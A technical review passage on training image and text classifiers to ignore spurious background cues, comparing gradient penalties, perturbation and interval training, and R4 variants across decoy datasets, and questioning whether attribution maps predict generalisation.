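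Results on Decoy MNIST fit this account. With PGD training, average accuracy rose from 19.1% at $\kappa=0.1$ to 62.5% at $\kappa=1$ and 74.6% at $\kappa=2$, then fell to 57.0% at $\kappa=5$, so larger perturbations are not always better.

### Why noise struggles with many pixels

Proposition 1 of Heo and colleagues describes a failure of independent noise. Suppose $D$ background pixels all equal the label $y$, and one core pixel equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every background pixel. The best linear predictor weights each pixel by the inverse of its noise variance, which gives

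$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{K}{K+D},\qquad w_{\text{background}}=\frac{1}{K+D}\ \text{ for each background pixel}.$$

When $K=4$, the core weight is 0.8 with a single background pixel. It falls to 0.01 with 392 background pixels (half of a 28 × 28 image), which together have a weight of 0.99.

This is because independent noise averages out. The mean of 392 noisy pixels is $y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{392}\approx0.05$, so a network can still recover the decoy almost perfectly by averaging. In photographs, averaging over a uniform patch of 30 × 30 pixels likewise reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.25 to about 0.008. CoRM's noise therefore hides fine texture much better than it hides the colour of a sky.

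Noise that shifts all background pixels by the same random amount doesn't average out. The whole background then carries no more information than one noisy pixel, and the core weight stays at 0.8 for any $D$. But the noise has to vary in the same way as the nuisance. Shared noise leaves the differences between pixels intact, so it would not hide a pattern of stripes.

Stronger independent noise also increases the core weight, which is $K/(K+D/\sigma^2)$ for noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A gradient penalty gives the same formula with $\lambda$ in place of $\sigma^2$, because the penalty and the noise are equivalent in a linear model. The table uses $K=4$.

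| Training | $D=1$ | $D=10$ | $D=392$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, $\sigma=1$ | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Independent noise, $\sigma=2$ | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Shared noise, $\sigma=1$ | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=1{,}000$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Heo and colleagues tried noise strengths up to 2 and penalty strengths up to 1,000. Matching the strongest penalty would require noise with $\sigma\approx32$, which might make a deep network very hard to train. The penalty's advantage in this example is therefore that a developer can increase its strength much further.

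Heo and colleagues present the proposition as a weakness of perturbation methods in general, but it covers only the version that averages over random noise. Suppose the background pixels share a total weight of 1 equally. With 392 pixels, independent noise with $\sigma=1$ typically moves the output by about 0.05. The worst perturbation with $\kappa=1$ moves all pixels in the same direction and changes the output by 1, however many pixels there are. This perturbation is easy to find in a linear model. For deep networks, Heo and colleagues argue that the search becomes harder as the number of pixels grows, which is plausible, but the proposition does not prove it.

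### Results on four datasets

Heo and colleagues used a network of three fully connected layers for Decoy MNIST, and one with four convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers for plants and ISIC. For the six-class subset of Salient ImageNet, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The first three data columns of the table show average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy with its standard deviation over three runs. The last column shows clean accuracy and RCS.

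| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plant leaves | ISIC | Salient ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.1 / 10.5 ± 5.4 | 71.3 / 54.8 ± 1.3 | 77.3 / 55.9 ± 2.3 | 96.4 / 0.479 |
| Group labels, no masks | 64.1 / 28.1 ± 0.1 | 74.2 / 58.0 ± 4.6 | 66.6 / 58.5 ± 10.7 | not tested |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 ± 1.1 | 72.4 / 68.2 ± 1.4 | 76.4 / 60.2 ± 7.4 | 88.3 / 0.525 |
| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 ± 0.7 | 67.9 / 54.2 ± 24.7 | 73.4 / 60.9 ± 3.0 | not tested |
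| Average noise | 29.5 / 19.5 ± 1.4 | 76.3 / 64.5 ± 0.3 | 77.1 / 55.2 ± 6.6 | not tested |
| PGD | 67.6 / 51.4 ± 0.3 | 79.8 / 78.5 ± 0.3 | 78.7 / 64.4 ± 4.3 | 93.8 / 0.587 |
| Intervals | 68.1 / 47.6 ± 2.0 | 76.6 / 73.8 ± 1.7 | 75.1 / 64.2 ± 1.2 | not tested |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 ± 0.4 | 79.4 / 76.7 ± 2.8 | 79.6 / 67.5 ± 1.1 | 94.6 / 0.650 |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 ± 0.6 | 81.7 / 80.1 ± 0.3 | 78.4 / 65.2 ± 1.8 | not tested |

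Average noise raised worst-group accuracy by almost 10 points on plants and 9 on Decoy MNIST, but not at all on ISIC. Heo and colleagues suggest that the useful background features in the plant images are small and unstable, so simple noise destroys them. The decoys and the coloured patches are large areas of nearly uniform colour, and Proposition 1 predicts that independent noise will fail on such areas.

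PGD and interval bounds were more reliable than the gradient penalty. On the plant dataset, both clearly beat it in worst-group accuracy. On ISIC, they scored about 4 points higher, but the penalty's standard deviation was 7.4 points.

Painting over the patches in benign ISIC images lowered accuracy on those images from 98.5% to 81.6% after training with intervals, less than half the 37-point fall after training with PGD. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to intervals covering every permitted perturbation, whereas PGD's search may miss the worst one. The loose bounds could also have helped by penalising sensitivity to changes larger than $\kappa$. However, the standard deviations after painting were about 17 points for both methods, so the difference may not be real.

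### Adding a gradient penalty

Combining a perturbation loss with a gradient penalty helped greatly on Decoy MNIST, where either method alone misclassified about half the images of the worst digit. The gains on other datasets were much smaller. On the plant dataset, adding the penalty to PGD lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.5% to 76.7%, although Heo and colleagues state that the combinations beat their components on every dataset.

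On the Salient ImageNet subset, noise on the irrelevant regions lowered the combined method's accuracy by 0.8 points, from 94.6% to 93.8%, and ERM's by 8.9 points. When the plant images had noisy backgrounds, the combined method's worst-group accuracy was 67.2%, 60.6% and 50.8% at the three noise strengths, which is 1, 7 and 16 points higher than the gradient penalty's. These tests favour a method trained on perturbed backgrounds, and the plant test did not include PGD alone, so it does not show how much combining PGD with the gradient penalty helps.

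The gradient measurements that pointed to over-smoothing on Decoy MNIST also help explain why combining the penalty with interval training worked so well there. The penalty alone weakened the network's response to both the digit and the decoy. Interval training alone made the network respond mainly to the digit, with a decoy gradient only 0.05 times the digit gradient, but left some sensitivity to the decoy. Heo and colleagues report that the combination had both a low decoy gradient and a low ratio of decoy to digit gradient, but they don't give the values.

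Even with a ratio of 0.05, a classifier can still rely substantially on the decoy. If 392 decoy pixels have equal gradients, changing them all by 1 alters the output by about 20 times the length of their gradient vector. The pixels of a uniformly coloured decoy change together in this way, which may be why interval training reached only 68.1% despite its low ratio.

The perturbation loss probably also stops the penalty from flattening the whole network, since the network still has to recognise the digit when the decoy changes. Both the perturbation loss and the penalty had to be strong enough. With a penalty strength of 1, average accuracy was between 93.8% and 97.5% for every $\kappa$ from 1 to 5, but only 58.5% for $\kappa=0.1$. With $\kappa=3$, it was between 91.6% and 96.9% for penalty strengths from 0.1 to 5, but only 75.5% for a strength of 0.0001. That is still 8 points above PGD with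 no penalty, which is surprising for such a weak penalty, so differences of this size between single settings are weak evidence.

The penalty can use attributions other than the input gradient. On Decoy MNIST, CDEP alone was no better than ERM, but adding it to PGD raised average accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8%. Adding a penalty on integrated gradients instead raised it to 80.5%. In a small vision transformer, adding a penalty on attention maps to PGD barely changed average accuracy, which went from 64.6% to 63.1%.

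## Penalising the largest gradient near each image

A background gradient of zero at the training images does not rule out reliance on the background, so Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla's method, "robustly right for the right reasons" (R4), evaluates the gradient on altered backgrounds as well. Ghitu and colleagues penalise the largest background gradient within a given range of background changes:

$$\min_\theta\ L(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\xi\|\le\kappa}\big\|m_i\odot\nabla_x f_\theta(x_i+m_i\odot\xi)\big\|_2.$$

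As in the perturbation losses of Heo and colleagues, $\kappa$ limits the size of the change. The step-shaped network from the earlier sections has a slope of 2 between its two flat parts. At a training image with $x_2=1$, the R4 maximum is zero for $\kappa$ below 0.5 and 2 above it. The worst-case squared error grows much more gradually and is only 0.04 at $\kappa=0.6$. R4 therefore penalises the hidden slope strongly as soon as the permitted changes reach it, but with a small $\kappa$ it does not detect the slope, and neither does the perturbation loss.

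Because the norm in R4 is not squared, a large $\lambda$ can make the background weight exactly zero, whereas the squared penalty only brings it close to zero. In the two-feature example, the risk is $\frac12-w_2+\frac34w_2^2$ and the R4 penalty is $\lambda|w_2|$, so the best background weight is $\frac23(1-\lambda)$ for $\lambda$ up to 1 and zero for any larger $\lambda$.

### Three ways to estimate the maximum

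Finding the exact maximum is NP-complete even for fully connected networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Ghitu and colleagues propose three approximations.

The sampled version (Rand-R4) tries random backgrounds:

1. Compute the gradient at the unaltered image.
2. Change the background pixels at random, within the limit $\kappa$, and compute the gradient again.
3. Measure the distance between the two gradients and keep it if it is the largest so far.
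4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $k$ samples and use the largest distance as the penalty.

The adversarial version (Adv-R4) replaces random sampling with a PGD search for the background that moves the gradient farthest from its value at the unaltered image. Both versions can underestimate the largest distance but cannot overestimate it, because each uses the distance measured at a background it has tried.

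The certified version (Cert-R4) overestimates it instead. It extends interval propagation from the network's output to its gradient:

1. Pass the background ranges forward, as in interval training, to find the range of inputs that each hidden unit can receive.
2. Convert each of these into a range for the unit's slope. For a ReLU unit, the slope is 1 if the whole input range is positive, 0 if it is all negative, and between 0 and 1 otherwise.
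3. Pass the slope ranges backwards through the weights to get a lower limit $\eta^L$ and an upper limit $\eta^U$ for each pixel's gradient.
4. For each pixel, take the limit that lies farther from the gradient at the unaltered image, and use these distances as the penalty.

A single neuron shows how the gradient at an image can differ from the largest gradient near it. Let $f(x)=2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+3x_2-1)$, with an object pixel $x_1=0.5$, a background pixel $x_2=0$ and $\kappa=0.5$. At the image, the input to the ReLU is −0.5, so the neuron is inactive and its gradient is zero. Over the permitted backgrounds, $x_2$ varies from −0.5 to 0.5 and the input from −2 to 1, so the slope of the ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying this slope by the weights 2 and 3 bounds the background gradient between 0 and 6. The upper bound is exact here, because the neuron is active when $x_2$ exceeds 1/6.

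A random background switches the neuron on with probability 1/3, so five samples all leave it off about 13% of the time. The adversarial search has no direction to follow, because the gradient stays at zero for small changes around the image. This problem is common to the raw scores of ReLU networks, because their gradients are piecewise constant. Differentiating a probability or the loss instead, or using a smoother activation function, would provide a direction. The search also needs a random start, because Ghitu and colleagues start it at the image itself, where the distance between the gradients is at its minimum of zero.

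With more neurons, the certified limits become loose. Suppose the network has a second neuron, identical to the first but with an output weight of −2. Their outputs always cancel, so the true gradient is zero everywhere. Interval propagation treats their slopes as independent, so it gives a range from −6 to 6 for the gradient.

According to Ghitu and colleagues, the certified version takes two forward and backward passes per image, compared with $k$ for the sampled version and $2k$ for the adversarial one. It therefore needs the fewest passes unless the others use only one or two steps, but it is still restricted to small networks because its bound is loose.

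### Size of the gradient or change in the gradient

In both the preprint and the journal version, the R4 objective penalises the *size* of the background gradient, but the formulas for all three approximations measure its *change* from the gradient at the image. In the one-neuron example, the largest size and the largest change are both 6, because the gradient at the image is zero. If the object pixel is 3 instead of 0.5, the neuron is active for every permitted background, so its background gradient is always 6. The largest size is then 6, but the largest change is 0.

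Any function that is linear in the background has the same property. In the two-feature example, a penalty on the change in the gradient would leave the background weight at its ERM value of 2/3 for every $\lambda$. If $f$ is a probability rather than a raw score, the gradient varies even when the score is linear, which partly fixes the problem.

The image experiments may not have followed these formulas literally. For a text task, Ghitu and colleagues describe versions of the sampled and adversarial methods that use the gradient itself, and their theoretical arguments also assume that R4 limits the gradient's size. An implementation should penalise that size, which for the certified version means taking the larger of $|\eta^L|$ and $|\eta^U|$ for each pixel. Adding the ordinary gradient penalty to a penalty on the change in the gradient also works, since the gradient's size at any permitted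 background is at most its size at the image plus the size of the change.

### What a small maximum guarantees

If the largest background gradient is small, the output can't change much when the background changes within the limit. Let $G$ be the maximum in the R4 objective. For a single output, the mean value theorem says that some point between the original and altered images, a fraction $t$ of the way along, satisfies

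$$f(x+m\odot\xi)-f(x)=\big(m\odot\nabla f(x+t\,m\odot\xi)\big)\cdot\xi,$$

so the output changes by at most $G\kappa$. ReLU networks have corners where the gradient does not exist, but adding up the slopes along the line between the images gives the same bound.

Ghitu and colleagues derive a weaker bound, $G\kappa(1+\kappa/2)$, from a second-order approximation. They state in their proof that a limit on the gradient "trivially" limits the second derivative, which is false. For example, the function $0.01\sin(100x_2)$ has a gradient of at most 1 but a second derivative of up to 100. Their bound still holds because it is larger than the one from the mean value theorem.

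The mistake affects their argument that R4 should outperform interval training combined with a gradient penalty. They say the combination neglects the extra term $G\kappa^2/2$, but that term comes from the derivation and is not needed to limit the change in the output.

They also compare the two methods on a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features. When interval training limits the change in the output to $\tau$, they bound the length of the irrelevant weight vector by $\sqrt D\,\tau/\kappa$. For R4, their bound is $\tau$. The factor $\sqrt D$ arises because they change one feature at a time, whereas changing all the features together in the worst direction gives $\tau/\kappa$. The two bounds also aren't comparable, because $\tau$ limits the gradient in the R4 bound and the change in the output in the other. R4 may still be the better method, but these arguments don't show that it is.

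The guarantee is also limited. The certified version lets every background pixel change by up to $\kappa$, so the total length of the change can reach $\kappa\sqrt D$. For a decoy of 392 pixels, the bound on the change in output is about $20G\kappa$. The bound does not cover backgrounds outside the permitted range, and training enforces it only around the training images. If the penalty measures the change in the gradient, a penalty of zero does not guarantee a stable prediction even within the range, as the linear function shows.

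### Results on six datasets

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on five image datasets and one text dataset. They trained small networks on Decoy MNIST, Decoy DERM, ISIC and plants. They used a pretrained ResNet-18 for the Salient ImageNet subset and the language model BERT for Decoy IMDB, a set of film reviews. In training, every positive review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review has one of the two words inserted at random.

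The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy with its standard deviation. The last column gives accuracy and RCS, for which the paper reports no spread. The smoothed gradient penalty is a baseline that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB | ISIC | Plant leaves | Salient ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
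| ERM | 63.9 / 22.4 ± 1.7 | 50.3 / 48.4 ± 0.0 | 50.0 / 0.1 ± 0.0 | 82.0 / 51.7 ± 3.1 | 70.8 / 52.5 ± 10.0 | 99.10 / 0.485 |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2 / 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.4 / 68.3 ± 8.8 | 71.4 / 64.7 ± 19.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 ± 4.1 | 74.5 / 64.8 ± 20.6 | 95.53 / 0.516 |
| Smoothed gradient penalty | 93.3 / 85.3 ± 1.9 | 71.0 / 70.8 ± 7.1 | 74.0 / 68.6 ± 25.3 | 86.2 / 64.6 ± 10.5 | 69.8 / 61.9 ± 24.5 | 96.42 / 0.534 |
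| Intervals | 89.7 / 83.7 ± 4.2 | 68.9 / 67.5 ± 9.6 | not tested | 82.8 / 69.6 ± 11.7 | 75.8 / 72.4 ± 21.2 | not tested |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 93.1 / 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.2 / 70.1 ± 5.6 | not tested | 83.3 / 70.9 ± 2.1 | 76.5 / 76.0 ± 5.1 | not tested |
| R4, sampled | 93.3 / 88.9 ± 1.4 | 71.1 / 69.5 ± 0.4 | 78.2 / 74.0 ± 5.4 | 87.3 / 78.2 ± 4.5 | 67.2 / 66.5 ± 29.2 | 98.21 / 0.624 |
| R4, adversarial | 93.5 / 89.5 ± 1.2 | 72.3 / 70.5 ± 1.3 | 86.8 / 83.0 ± 12.3 | 85.7 / 66.7 ± 1.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 ± 5.7 | 99.10 / 0.685 |
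| R4, certified | 97.0 / 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.2 / 78.1 ± 4.9 | not tested | 85.4 / 71.5 ± 9.2 | 82.7 / 82.3 ± 1.1 | not tested |

As a rough test, these differences can be compared with the sum of the two standard deviations. The certified version's worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST is 6.7 points higher than that of intervals plus a gradient penalty, clearly more than the sum. On plants, the gain of 6.3 points only just exceeds the sum of 6.2. On Decoy DERM, the worst-group gain of 8 points does not exceed the sum, but the gain in average accuracy is well above it. On ISIC, the certified version is hardly better than the combination.

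The sampled version did best on ISIC, beating the combination by 7.2 points against a combined spread of 6.6. The adversarial version, which searches for the maximum more deliberately, was about 4 points worse than the combination there. On plants the order reversed, and the sampled version's average accuracy was below that of ERM. Ghitu and colleagues write that the certified version is best on all but one of the eight measures for the four datasets where they tested it. Their figures show it best on six, because the sampled version beats it on both ISIC measures. A developer who doesn't know in advance which version suits the data would benefit less than the best result in each column suggests.

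The worst-group figures may also overstate several methods' accuracy. On plants, the sampled version has an average accuracy of 67.2% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and a worst-group accuracy of 66.5% with a standard deviation of 29.2. If Ghitu and colleagues had taken the worse class in each run, its accuracy could never exceed that run's average, and with the means less than one point apart, the standard deviations would have to be much closer. They probably averaged each class's accuracy over the runs and reported the lower mean, in which case the worse class in a typical run scored well below 66.5%. The certified version's result on Decoy DERM shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

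Comparing the sampled version with the smoothed gradient penalty helps separate the benefit of penalising the maximum from the benefit of using nearby inputs. The sampled version has higher worst-group accuracy on four of the five datasets with worst-group results, but only the Decoy MNIST difference exceeds the combined spread, and only slightly. So the evidence that penalising the maximum works better than penalising the average is modest.

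### Larger networks and changes of architecture

Ghitu and colleagues left all interval-based methods out of their ResNet-18 and BERT experiments because interval bounds scale poorly to large networks. This excluded the strongest version of their own method and its strongest competitor. On the Salient ImageNet subset, the adversarial version raised RCS from 0.485 to 0.685 while matching ERM's accuracy of 99.10%. The four accuracies reported for this subset match one, two, four and five errors on 112 test images, so ERM and the adversarial version probably made one error each. The large rise in RCS is encouraging, but without a spread it's unclear how much of it would recur. Ghitu and colleagues also did not test PGD combined with a gradient penalty, which had reached an RCS of 0.650 on a similar subset in experiments by Heo and colleagues.

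On BERT, the adversarial version's average accuracy was 15 points higher than the gradient penalty's, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. Its worst-group accuracy was 18 points higher, but this difference is uncertain because both methods' worst-group accuracy varied so much between runs.

The certified version was sensitive to architecture even among small networks. Its accuracy on Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM dropped rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues added layers to the tuned architecture or removed them. They suggest that it needs new settings after every such change. The sampled and adversarial versions were less sensitive to these changes, and in some cases their worst-group accuracy was 40 points higher than that of earlier methods. But the adversarial version lost accuracy on Decoy MNIST when the weight decay moved away from its tuned value.

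Ghitu and colleagues also measured the gap between the gradient's certified upper and lower limits, which reflects how much the gradient could vary under permitted changes. On Decoy MNIST, certified training reduced this gap from 497 to 0.93 for the decoy and from 332 to 39 for the rest of the image, so the effect was mostly confined to the decoy. On plants, the gap fell by a factor of about 45 for both the background (from 4,011 to 89) and the leaf (from 4,411 to 98), which looks like general smoothing rather than a loss of sensitivity to the background in particular. Accuracy on altered backgrounds was still 12 points higher than with ERM, so smoothing the whole network may have helped on this dataset.

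## Why a low penalty need not mean low reliance

A low attribution penalty can mean that the network has stopped using the background, but the penalty can also be low while the network still relies on it. Over-smoothing can cause this, as can gradients that vanish only at the training images. Other causes depend on the layer where the attribution is measured during training, or on what the mask leaves out.

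### Background information at object positions

A unit in a deep layer also responds to pixels around its position, so a grid cell over the object may contain information about the background. Penalties on activations or Grad-CAM maps treat that cell as if it contained information only about the object.

A penalty on background activations or Grad-CAM values can be zero even when the classifier relies entirely on the background. Suppose an image is a row of two pixels, an object pixel $x_1$ followed by a background pixel $x_2=\pm1$ that equals the label on every training image. A convolutional layer computes each activation from only the pixel to its right, so $h_1=\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ at the object position and $h_2=0$ at the background position, which has no pixel to its right. The score $2h_1-1$ then equals the label on every training image and depends only on the background pixel. But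 the Grad-CAM map is $(h_1,0)$, so both it and the activation are zero at the background position, and a penalty on either one there is zero. An input-gradient penalty detects the reliance, because the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is 2 whenever $x_2=1$.

Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, found signs of this mixing in segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. They used photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors, and a version of Waterbirds in which the network labels each pixel as landbird, waterbird or background. The balanced Waterbirds training set had 615 images of each combination of bird and background, and the test set had 642. The correlated training set had 1,167 images of each type of bird on its usual background and 62 on the other.

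With a ResNet-50 encoder and cross-entropy loss, the share of bird pixels labelled as the wrong type of bird was 5.7% after balanced training and 12.6% after correlated training. The share labelled as background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%, so the network still detected the birds but more often assigned them the wrong type. Correlated training increased these label flips in all eight combinations of encoder and training method on birds, and in six of eight on cats and dogs.

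Achara and colleagues then averaged the encoder's features over the object's pixels in each image and trained a linear classifier (a "probe") to predict the background from these averages. After correlated training, a few principal components of the features were enough to predict it, and the effect was stronger for birds than for cats and dogs. The bird result is also easier to interpret. The birds and backgrounds come from different photographs and the evaluation images are balanced, so the bird's own pixels should carry almost no information about the background. That information probably came from the pixels around the bird. With cats and dogs, it could also come from the animal's own pixels, because the light on the animal can differ between indoor and outdoor photographs.

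A probe shows that a network's features contain certain information, but not that the network uses it. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes this point about a hair-colour classifier whose features also reveal a person's sex. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adds that accurate linear probes often rely on features that merely correlate with the concept they are meant to detect.

Even with a neutral colour filling the background, networks from correlated training still tended to flip more labels than those from balanced training, especially on birds. Since the original background was gone, these extra errors suggest that correlated training had also produced worse features for telling the birds apart. None of these networks was trained with an attribution penalty, so the experiments show that background information can reach object positions, but not that a penalty causes this.

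Replacing the background in the input image reveals such reliance, whichever positions carry the information.

### Lower scores on one attribution

A network's attributions can change a lot while its predictions stay the same. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared the two for six correction methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They measured how strongly three attribution methods highlighted the decoy in each trained network, including LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in output. The table shows their results on small clothing images containing decoys, where a network trained without decoys reached 89.1% accuracy. Lower attribution scores are better.

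| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.3% | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.4% | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Extra images with altered decoys | 87.7% | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |
| Influence penalty | 87.6% | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 78.6% | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| CDEP | 76.7% | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Grad-CAM reward on the object | 58.2% | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |

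The Grad-CAM penalty had by far the lowest Grad-CAM score, but three other methods were about 9 to 11 points more accurate. Rewarding Grad-CAM on the object lowered the score on the decoy without improving accuracy, while CDEP raised both.

LIME, which none of the methods penalised, ranks the networks in almost the same order as accuracy does, which may be because it measures what happens when pixels are removed. The two agreed less closely on Decoy MNIST, where the Grad-CAM reward raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6% but only lowered the LIME score from 59.8 to 53.8. An attribution that training did not target is therefore a useful second check, but it can't replace a test with altered decoys.

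On skin lesions, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the Grad-CAM score on the patches from 35.2 to 0.9, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues count this as an improvement in the explanations. If the test images had the same correlation between patches and benign labels, the predictions may also have improved without a gain in accuracy.

On Decoy MNIST, CDEP gained 17.8 points of accuracy with arbitrary masks, which should not help, and 18.2 with correct ones, so the position of the mask hardly mattered. An arbitrary mask is a good control for any method because it separates the effect of the mask's position from that of general regularisation.

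### Shortcuts that the mask leaves out

If the mask is incomplete, the penalty can be low while the network still relies on a shortcut. Suppose we add a third feature to the two-pixel model. The object feature $x_1$ matches the label in 90% of images, while the masked background feature $x_2$ and an unmasked shortcut $x_3$ match it in all of them. ERM with slight weight decay gives weights close to $(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. Penalising $w_2$ changes them to roughly $(0,\,0,\,1)$. The penalty falls almost to zero, but the network still gives the object almost no weight. Reversing $x_3$ alone now makes every prediction wrong, whereas under ERM the two shortcuts would have cancelled out.

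The unmasked shortcut could be another artefact. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised attributions on the coloured patches, heatmaps highlighted the unmasked dark corners of some skin photographs. The heatmaps alone do not prove that the network relied on the corners, but they gave the researchers something specific to test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes detection as a prerequisite for mitigation, since many correction methods require the developer to know the shortcut already.

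Masks that cover only part of a known artefact weaken some methods less than others. On Decoy MNIST, the input-gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.6 points with partial masks and 19.9 with full ones. The Grad-CAM penalty gained only 9.5 points with partial masks, compared with 18.5 with full ones, although Friedrich and colleagues describe the two kinds of mask as nearly equivalent for all methods. On clothes, the input-gradient penalty also gained less with partial masks, 24.2 points instead of 31.1.

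A classifier can also use the object's own texture, size or position as a shortcut, which a background mask does not penalise. Fatima and colleagues pasted objects at different sizes onto backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. On random backgrounds, a ResNet-50 with 76.13% clean accuracy correctly classified 46.58% of centred objects that were 112 pixels wide, but only 8.71% of those that were 56 pixels wide. On the objects' own backgrounds, accuracy still fell from 65.87% to 38.62%. Smaller objects contain less detail, so the fall does not prove that the network used size as a shortcut.

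The object's position also matters. A ResNet-50 trained with more data augmentation had higher clean accuracy (80.33%) than the first network, but lower accuracy on 112-pixel objects in the top-right corner of random backgrounds (36.40% against 46.57%). A developer can test for the effects of position and size by moving and resizing the object on a fixed background.

### Does better-placed attribution mean better generalisation?

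The main negative evidence comes from *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019). They tested whether networks with attributions in the right region also perform better when a correlation reverses. In one task, ResNet-18 networks had to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections. During training, 90% of the ill patients came from one collection, and in the test 90% came from the other. A circular mask covered the edges of the image. The other task was to detect pneumonia. The correlated nuisance was the direction of the X-ray beam, and expert-drawn boxes marked the core region.

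Besides ERM and the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, they tested four methods:

- Shuffling trains on images with the background pixels in random order.
- ActDiff penalises the distance between the network's features for an image and for its shuffled copy.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell these features apart, and trains the classifier to prevent this.
- GradMask penalises the background gradient of the difference between the two logits.

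The table shows averages over ten runs. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the reversed correlation misled the network. Overlap compares the core region to an equal number of pixels, those with the largest input gradients.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
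|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Shuffling | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff had the highest AUC although its overlap was slightly lower than ERM's. GradMask had the highest overlap, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Overlap and AUC rose together on synthetic images where a box in the corner predicted the class, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship on X-rays. They now doubt that attribution maps can show whether a network has overfitted.

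However, GradMask's better overlap on pneumonia did come with less reliance on the reversed correlation, since its AUC was 0.49 against ERM's 0.20. The experiments also barely tested the input-gradient penalty, because the hyperparameter search selected $\lambda=10^{-4}$, the lowest value allowed, in both tasks.

ActDiff's penalty may not explain its success on pneumonia either. In a wider search, ActDiff reached an AUC of 0.71 with $\lambda\approx10^{-12}$, which is practically no penalty. The learning rate in those runs was almost 600 times lower than ERM's, which may have mattered more. Whatever the cause, these networks generalised better even though their attributions were no better placed.

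The masks were also poorly suited to the nuisances. Beam direction changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the background, and Zech and colleagues had found that cues identifying the hospital were spread across much of the image. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not remove confounders inside the core region. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against using overlap to judge a network than against penalising reliance on an artefact confined to the background.

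The settings were chosen using validation images in which the correlation was reversed, as in the test images. In another experiment, the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, and $\lambda$ was fixed at 1. Validation AUC on hearts was at least 0.93 for every method, but test AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. On pneumonia, every method's test AUC was below 0.5.

Attributions can still reveal some spurious cues. Adebayo and colleagues put every bird on one sky and every dog on one bamboo forest, then compared maps from 15 attribution methods with a reference map based on the attribution for the same background without the animal. The similarity scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical, but they ranged from 0.06 to 0.70 when the maps were compared with a plain mask of the background. A single background for each class is also much easier to spot than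 a subtle cue spread across many images.

### Testing whether the highlighted pixels matter

Hundal and colleagues answer doubts about attention maps by testing faithfulness separately from overlap with the object. Faithfulness is the extent to which the highlighted pixels affect the prediction, which they test in two ways:

1. Blank out pixels from the most to the least highlighted, and record the network's confidence. It should fall quickly.
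2. Start with a blank image and restore the pixels in the same order. Confidence should recover quickly.

Compared with networks guided by CLIP regions, CAMAL had a 39% smaller area under the confidence curve in the first test and a 35.3% larger area in the second. This is evidence that CAMAL's maps identify pixels that affect the output, which overlap alone cannot show.

The removal test still gives little information about reliance on the background. Blanking out the object should lower the confidence of any network that uses the object, including one that also relies on the background. The networks' curves also come from different edits, because each network's own map determines the order in which pixels are removed. Replacing the background in the same way for both networks would be a more relevant test.

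Training on images with altered backgrounds acts directly on the classifier's predictions, without using attributions. This avoids the problem of misleading attributions, but it still depends on a suitable mask. In Viviano and colleagues' experiment with unshifted validation images, shuffling the background gave the highest test AUC in both tasks, but the AUC on pneumonia was only 0.43. When the training data had no correlation with the beam direction, shuffling lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.50.

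The table lists symptoms that a developer may see after training, with a likely cause and a test for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution at a deep layer is low, but new backgrounds change the predictions | Object positions carry background information | Measure input gradients and replace the background in the input |
| Attribution falls equally on the object and the background | Over-smoothing | Compare the ratio of background to object gradients with ERM's |
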